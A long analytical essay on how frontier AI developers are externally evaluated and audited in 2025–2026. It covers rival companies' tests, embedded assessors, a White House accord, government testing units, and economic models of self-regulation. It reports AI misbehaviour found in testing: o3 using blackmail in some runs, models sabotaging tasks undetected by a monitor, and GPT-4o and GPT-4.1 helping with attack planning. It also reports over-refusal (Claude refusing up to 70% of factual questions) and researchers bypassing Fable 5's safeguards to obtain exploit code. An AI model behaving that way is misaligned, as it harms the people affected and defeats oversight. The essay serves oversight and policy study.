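In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, a direct exchange that the accountants' institute would have forbidden. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own report on the same day, 27 August.

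Each company tested only models the other had already released, using the same API as paying developers. Each also turned off some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with that model. The exercise covered only the models' behaviour, so neither company learned whether the other followed its own safety procedures.

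Most of Anthropic's work was automated. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude played users in thousands of simulated conversations. Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without any indication of which model had produced them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but it used blackmail in 9% of runs in scenarios designed to elicit it.

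OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept them from inventing answers but made them less useful.

These reports do not look like an exchange of favours. Each company seriously criticised a competitor, and Anthropic also reported that its own models were more successful than OpenAI's at sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing. It attributed most of that difference to its test equipment, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

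Rivals may be more likely to test each other unfairly than too gently. Anthropic had built much of its testing equipment for Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tools in about 6% of conversations. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. A developer can therefore dispute a competitor's finding by blaming the test, sometimes correctly.

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, a successor to the models Anthropic had tested. The findings could help the companies improve later models but came too late to affect the release of the models tested.

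If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, Anthropic could still have tested OpenAI's public models as an ordinary customer, to the extent the terms of service allowed and with the filters on, and other researchers could have repeated any disputed test. Elon Musk's 2026 proposal that rivals test models before release would make the results more timely but lose these advantages. A developer would have to give an unreleased product to a competitor, and nobody outside the two companies could check the competitor's findings until the launch.

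OpenAI called the exercise a valuable way to evaluate safety across the industry and found the tests fairly easy to run, though it wanted more standardised equipment. Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because the exchanges take a lot of organising and require expertise in another company's models. They thought developers could reach more evaluators by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

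### The promise of "employee-like access"

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trained it or used it internally. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments mainly as model tests that could support or confirm the company's safety claims. Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face required the company's internal records as well.

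Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated the break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave them two days on site and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of it themselves.

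In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Such embedded assessors work inside a company over a longer period, rather than only testing a model from outside. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". In October an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was bringing in independent evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

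On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, which were with four organisations that study the safety of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ considerably, as the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can interview |
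| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run in the first phase; a wider study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

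Depending on the task, the assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, which is much more than a customer of OpenAI could see. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend.

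METR had also argued that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. By that standard, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

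Access to messages and staff matters because an assessor may not know which documents to ask for. An engineer's complaint on Slack could point to a test the company skipped or a result that worried somebody. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may therefore keep quiet.

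In October three OpenAI safety researchers announced that the company had fired them, which gave their colleagues another reason to be cautious. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

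These former employees have a grievance against OpenAI, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the company was right to dismiss them. The published terms confirm their complaint about access either way. A real employee would not normally need the company's approval to talk to each colleague.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting with a limited trial is reasonable, since a leak of unreleased models or security details could do serious harm. But Altman had promised more, and OpenAI's reply does not explain the difference.

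thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main job of a peer reviewer in accounting. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

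### What an assessor can do about a refusal

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most explicit about disputes. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two planned reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions.

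Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Apollo is formally allowed to disclose more than INPO does, or than the Public Oversight Board could under the 2000 settlement. But Apollo cannot compel OpenAI to produce a document, and a finding published without the supporting evidence will persuade few people who do not already trust Apollo. Transluce has less protection because it cannot publicly report a problem with a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

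METR could refuse an agreement it found too narrow, or withdraw if OpenAI interfered, but an evaluator needs access to do its work, and few companies train frontier models. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies would keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes his testimony.

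Saurous did not say that METR had softened a finding. His admission is still valuable, because an evaluator gains little by admitting publicly that it feels this pressure. It also shows why paying assessors from a common fund, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would not be enough to make them independent. They would still need OpenAI's permission to see its models.

An assessor may also hope that its client will buy it, as well as give it another contract. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Declining so much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might still want to buy it.

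Lawsuits may narrow these assessments further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the week it announced the agreements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face case as its example. A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to withhold incident records from anyone who might publish them. Litigation similarly kept the Enron audits out of Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen.

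### The four layers of the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, applies to more companies than OpenAI's programme but, at 308 words, contains far less detail. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI also signed it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The original text had no firm deadlines. The White House announced the dates on 3 December, after officials had met representatives of the companies:

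- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems. It must announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for them by 31 January 2027.
- Internal team: a group of employees makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The company must form this team by 31 December.
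- External auditor: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. The company must hire one by 31 December.
- Board committee: an independent committee of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find. The companies "will aim" to have this committee review compliance by 31 January, in the White House's words quoted by CNA.

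The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor might use that month to suggest stricter standards, but it might also agree to an audit without knowing how little the standards will require.

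The external auditor judges whether controls work "as intended", and the company largely decides what it intends. A weak control that works as designed could therefore pass. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness found a similar fault in the accountants' peer review standards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could solve this problem if they agree on strict ones.

### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

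Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this freedom an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But a company can probably also replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one, much as a hospital can change accreditors.

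OpenAI says that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but they cover only some of those commitments. The assessments concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. The accord also calls for controls on biosecurity and chemical threats. To have those checked, OpenAI seems to need another auditor or a broader agreement with one of the current assessors.

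The external auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the report or send it to the government. If management refuses to give the auditor a document, the auditor can complain to the committee, whose members have more authority inside the company than any outsider. They can question executives and press them to fix problems, which the Public Oversight Board could not do at an audit firm.

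How much this helps depends on the directors. Even independent directors owe their duties to the company, and a founder who controls the board may be able to replace them. If the committee sides with management, the auditor can resign, but the public may never learn why unless the auditor's contract allows it to disclose the reason.

David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He added that new generations of models now come weeks apart. Audits may struggle to keep up. Apollo's assessment alone will take four months, during which OpenAI could replace some of the models Apollo is studying.

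### Whether the FTC could enforce the promises

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Los Angeles Times reports that the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the accord lacked the specific testing and transparency guidelines in the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. She believes that self-regulation has consistently failed.

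The FTC may nevertheless be able to punish a company that breaks its promises. It can act against deceptive business practices, which generally means claims likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC could step in if the companies broke their commitments, because they made them publicly.

The theory would work best against a specific false statement. If a company announced that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, the FTC would only need to show that the claim was false and mattered to customers. A company that hired a lax auditor would be much harder to punish, because the accord does not define a good audit or say what makes internal controls "robust". The case against a company whose board committee met in March instead of January would also be weak, because the companies promised only to aim for January.

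Unlike an embedded assessor, the FTC can demand documents and testimony. It has already opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to use those powers. It could therefore obtain an audit report that a company had refused to publish. But a deception case would depend on whether the company had told the truth about its safety work, and a company could describe its model accurately even if the model was dangerous. Enforcing promises could also lead companies to promise less.

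The FTC is not a neutral enforcer, either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that met the companies to set the deadlines (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). If Gadinis is right that the FTC now answers to the White House, the President could press it to pursue a company that had criticised him and overlook the same failure at another. The Cato Institute also worries that the accord sets no clear limits on what the government can do to a company that falls short.

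A developer that never signed the accord has made no promise under it that the FTC could enforce. The accord states that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, but only six companies signed. A new developer could train a model as capable as the signatories' without hiring an auditor, and the FTC would need another legal ground to act against it.

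## Governments that disagree over who should check AI developers

The United States and Britain each have a government unit that tests frontier AI models, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted the work of both. It told the American unit to stop publishing its results and asked developers not to share new models with the British one. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, although testers from both countries had examined the model's safeguards. A private evaluator would need to work with these governments and with states such as California that want their own auditors.

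### The American testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply versions with weakened safeguards so testers can see what the model itself can do. ExecutiveGov reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

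The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted days in April 2026 before the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had just realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

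In June Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the President's executive order on AI security. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources, describes a struggle inside the administration, in which some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. On 30 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter questioning the halt. The centre went on testing models privately, but in November it was still not publishing its assessments.

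The White House has also sought closer ties with the centre's staff. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

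Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret. Others think that a unit close to the President would be more prominent and perhaps better funded.

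Both could be right, since a testing unit can gain influence inside a government while losing the freedom to contradict it in public. So far there is more evidence that the centre has lost this freedom than that it has gained influence. In November, five months after it stopped publishing, it had no permanent director and no reported budget increase. There is a legitimate reason to keep a report secret when it would teach people how to attack a network, but the centre could still publish a general conclusion without the method. Nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, though outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the reports stay private.

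Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre permanent by law. That would make it harder to close, but the law would not protect the centre's findings unless it also gave the centre a right to publish them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was skilled enough at breaking into software that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that were supposed to keep its users from using those skills.

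On 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had bypassed one of these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). Cairncross then called a White House meeting, and officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, The Decoder reports.

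At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

Lutnick relied on export controls for his legal authority. His department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under another rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it.

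Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers people who use a model over the internet. The model never leaves Anthropic's servers, and export law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter also imposed the licence on the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous output. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

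The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

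Anthropic later tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

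If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, this bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But the comparison comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government has not published a technical rebuttal. Any gap in the safeguards also gave officials reason to worry about what a more determined attacker might get through, because Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards.

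Outside evaluation did not prevent the suspension. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It also claims that the government explicitly approved the release. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and went ahead anyway. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic had openly acknowledged that narrow bypasses would probably be found.

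The finding that mattered came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was not an appointed evaluator. The finding reached the Treasury Secretary partly by chance. A better test report might not have changed the decision, because trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite.

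Testing had a larger role in ending the suspension. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so the public knows its conclusion only from Anthropic.

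The two sides also had no common scale for how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with four measures:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first measure. A private body could help by applying the scale before a dispute begins. However, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and a government may not accept one written by the companies whose products it would grade.

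### Britain's loss of early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models because developers agree to share them, and it cannot compel an American company to do so. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. His staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

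Later that month ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that Cairncross's office had asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying these were American companies and the policy applied to every new frontier model.

The official described an order of testing, with the United States first, rather than a permanent ban. That could explain how the British institute tested Astra before release. But a developer may launch a model soon after the American tests finish, which would leave Britain no time to find a problem before customers start using it.

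On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test the latest models before release. It was already examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had lobbied Washington for the change. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

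No published order or law required the restriction, and a request from the White House seems to have been enough. The British institute has more money than CAISI and does not answer to the President, and it had published a serious weakness in an OpenAI model earlier in the year. It was therefore well placed to contradict the American government, but only about models that government let it see. A private evaluator would be at least as vulnerable to losing access, since it would have no minister to lobby for it.

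### California's licensed auditors

California is trying to create outside evaluators whose authority comes from state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

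He also appointed four experts to recommend further steps: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins. The two existing laws establish and regulate auditors, and the recommendations in the experts' November report would require developers to use them.

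The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The experts also want California to consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. This would remove a weakness that accounting and hospital inspection shared, by preventing developers from replacing a demanding auditor with a lenient one. It would also reduce the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators, because auditors would not need to please developers to win their next assignment.

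However, licensing would make auditors more dependent on the state. An official who can revoke a licence or withhold assignments can punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding, such as that a model is safe when the governor has called it dangerous. California could limit this risk by assigning auditors at random from a qualified list and letting them challenge the loss of a licence in court.

The report keeps the shutdown power separate from the audit. State officials could use it if a company refused to contain a system that had gone out of control, and developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut a model down. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, which would help give officials better evidence than a competitor's phone call. The June suspension shows why officials would also need a published standard for an emergency,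 preferably one that required an auditor's written findings when time allowed.

Legislators can introduce bills based on the report when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic cautiously welcomed the report.

### Europe and Australia

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. The exception for failed searches is sensible given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers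 little reason to help end that shortage.

Australia announced its plan for compulsory evaluation in November 2026, on the same day it released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical help. The law firm Piper Alderman notes that there is no draft law yet, so nobody has settled what an evaluation must include or how it would protect a developer's secrets.

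The Australian plan also leaves open whether the government could use a company's own incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on such use, to encourage companies to report early and openly. The November announcement did not mention these limits, although the government has agreed to explore something similar. American utilities made the same argument for keeping INPO's evaluations confidential. Limits on use are better than secrecy because they can protect a company that reports a fault without hiding the fault from others.

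### Federal pressure on state laws

A Californian audit might not survive a dispute with the federal government. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

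An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and a statutory conflict is hard to show without a federal law on frontier AI safety. California could probably defend a licensing requirement for auditors more easily than a shutdown order, because states have long licensed professions. Shutting down a model could cut off customers across the country, and opponents could then claim that California was interfering with interstate trade.

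### One verdict and two governments

When governments disagree about a model that runs from one company's servers, the government with the power to stop it prevails, whether or not it has better evidence. If the developers' planned standards authority had existed in June and had certified Fable 5, Britain might have accepted the certificate while the United States rejected it. Anthropic would still have had to switch the model off for everyone, including British customers, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

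A certificate would offer no better protection under the federal government's voluntary testing scheme. The Brennan Center observes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they could face legal and financial retaliation.

The private body could at least give every government the same answer. It would help to separate its testers' measurements from the judgment that a model is safe enough to sell. For example, testers might find that a certain bypass of the model's safeguards works in one attempt out of a hundred and reveals nothing that weaker models do not. That finding should be the same in London, Washington and Sacramento, and other testers can check it. Governments can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, but a government that rejected the body's conclusion could still use its measurements if the body published them and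 changed them only in response to new evidence.

This becomes much harder when one government keeps its evidence secret. In June even Anthropic did not receive a written explanation of the security concern, and a private evaluator cannot repeat a test it has not seen. If the evaluator sent staff with security clearance to review the evidence and then withdrew its certificate, readers could not tell whether it did so because of the evidence or political pressure. It could say publicly that it had relied on material it could not disclose, as Apollo may do when OpenAI withholds something, but a foreign government would still have to take its word.

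The evaluator might also lose the use of some of its staff. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals working inside Anthropic, and a similar order would presumably stop a British or Canadian tester at an American evaluator from using the model. Hiring only Americans would avoid that problem but give other governments less reason to trust the results. Separate teams in several countries could run the same tests and compare their findings, which would make it harder for one government to suppress a result. They would still need early access to the model, and in September a White House request was apparently enough to deny Britain that access.

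## What made these bodies strict or lax

The older self-regulatory bodies differed in too many ways for a simple comparison to explain why some were stricter than others. INPO picked its own inspectors, kept its ratings secret and worked alongside a regulator that could shut down reactors. American audit firms picked their own reviewers, the grades were public, and the SEC rarely intervened. If INPO was stricter, any of these differences could explain why.

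Evidence from other fields helps to separate these causes. Economists have modelled the threat of government action, the chemical industry ran a self-regulatory code without using penalties, and an experiment in India changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid.

### The threat of government

A private body may investigate its members more often if it expects that the government will otherwise investigate them itself. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, worked out when this should happen. In their model, agents such as brokers handle investments for clients. Clients cannot see whether an investment turned out well or badly, so a dishonest agent can report a good result as a bad one and keep the difference.

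A client can discourage dishonesty by promising the agent a share of any good result, so that the agent earns more by being honest. Relying on investigation and punishment instead costs the client less, but it works only if investigations are frequent enough. The self-regulatory body decides how often to investigate, and it wants its members to earn as much as possible.

The body therefore investigates less often than clients would like. When punishment is unlikely, clients must offer larger success fees to keep agents honest, and the members collect those fees. The agents still compete for clients, but no single agent can change how often the body investigates. Only the risk of losing clients keeps the body from investigating even less, because some will put their money elsewhere if the fees are too high.

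In this model, laxity makes clients pay larger fees, and those fees keep agents from committing fraud. An industry could therefore have few scandals and still overcharge its customers. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), by the same economists, adds that the body sets lower penalties than clients would choose and may even investigate less when investigations become cheaper.

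The government acts after the body decides how often to investigate. It cares about clients and can add its own investigations, but each one costs more than the body's because the government knows less about the industry. Clients bear that cost, and some of them leave, which hurts the members too. The body can avoid this by investigating as often as the government would have on its own, since the government then has no reason to add more investigations.

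In *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) illustrate the model with plausible numbers that were not measured in any real industry. An investment has a one-in-four chance of success, and it pays 200 if it succeeds and 20 if it fails. An investigation costs the body 10 and the government 40. Each can choose among three rates of investigation.

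| Share of reported bad results the body investigates | Gains if there is no government | Government's best response | Gains after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Members 10, clients 1 | Investigate 67% | Members 8, clients 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, clients 7 | Investigate another 32% | Members 10, clients 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, clients 13 | Do nothing | Members 11, clients 13 |

With no government, the body investigates 32% of bad results, because its members then earn 17. Once a government can respond, that choice earns them only 10, and the body does better by investigating 67%. The clients' gain rises from 7 to 13, although the government never investigates anyone. Someone who counted government investigations might therefore wrongly conclude that the threat was unnecessary.

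The threat can also fail to keep the body strict. In another version of the example, investments succeed half the time, so members profit much more from lenient enforcement. The body could keep the government out by investigating 89% of bad results, but its members would earn only 15. If it investigates 37%, the government adds another 37% and the members earn 31, so the body leaves half the investigating to the government. When leniency is this profitable, the government needs enough investigators to carry out its threat.

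Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the roles of the body and the government, and their choices matched the model's predictions. The players could see the payoffs in a table, so the experiment shows that people respond to these incentives once they know them, but not that the boards of real self-regulatory bodies face the same incentives.

The Joint Commission offers a rough test of whether a regulator's power makes a body stricter. CMS made it stop giving hospices notice of inspections. CMS could refuse approval for hospices but not for hospitals, which were still getting notice years later. Hospitals may also have resisted more effectively than hospices, so the regulator's power is probably not the whole explanation. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers, also seems to have responded to its regulator, bringing more cases against its larger firms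 once it knew the SEC was concerned.

The model assumes that the government can see how hard the body works, but the SEC supervised the NASD for half a century without noticing what the dealers were doing. If a regulator sees only the number of inspections or the length of reports, a private body has a reason to produce more of both, whether or not they find anything. The accountants' institute wanted peer review partly to persuade Congress that no law was necessary, and a programme can do that without being strict.

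The model also assumes that the government wants what is best for clients. In January 2002 the SEC was negotiating with the audit firms without involving the Public Oversight Board, and in 2026 the White House told the American testing centre to stop publishing. An official with other aims can use the same threat to make a private body quieter or more lenient.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

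Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe. Americans already had a poor opinion of chemical companies when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Their opinion then got worse. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

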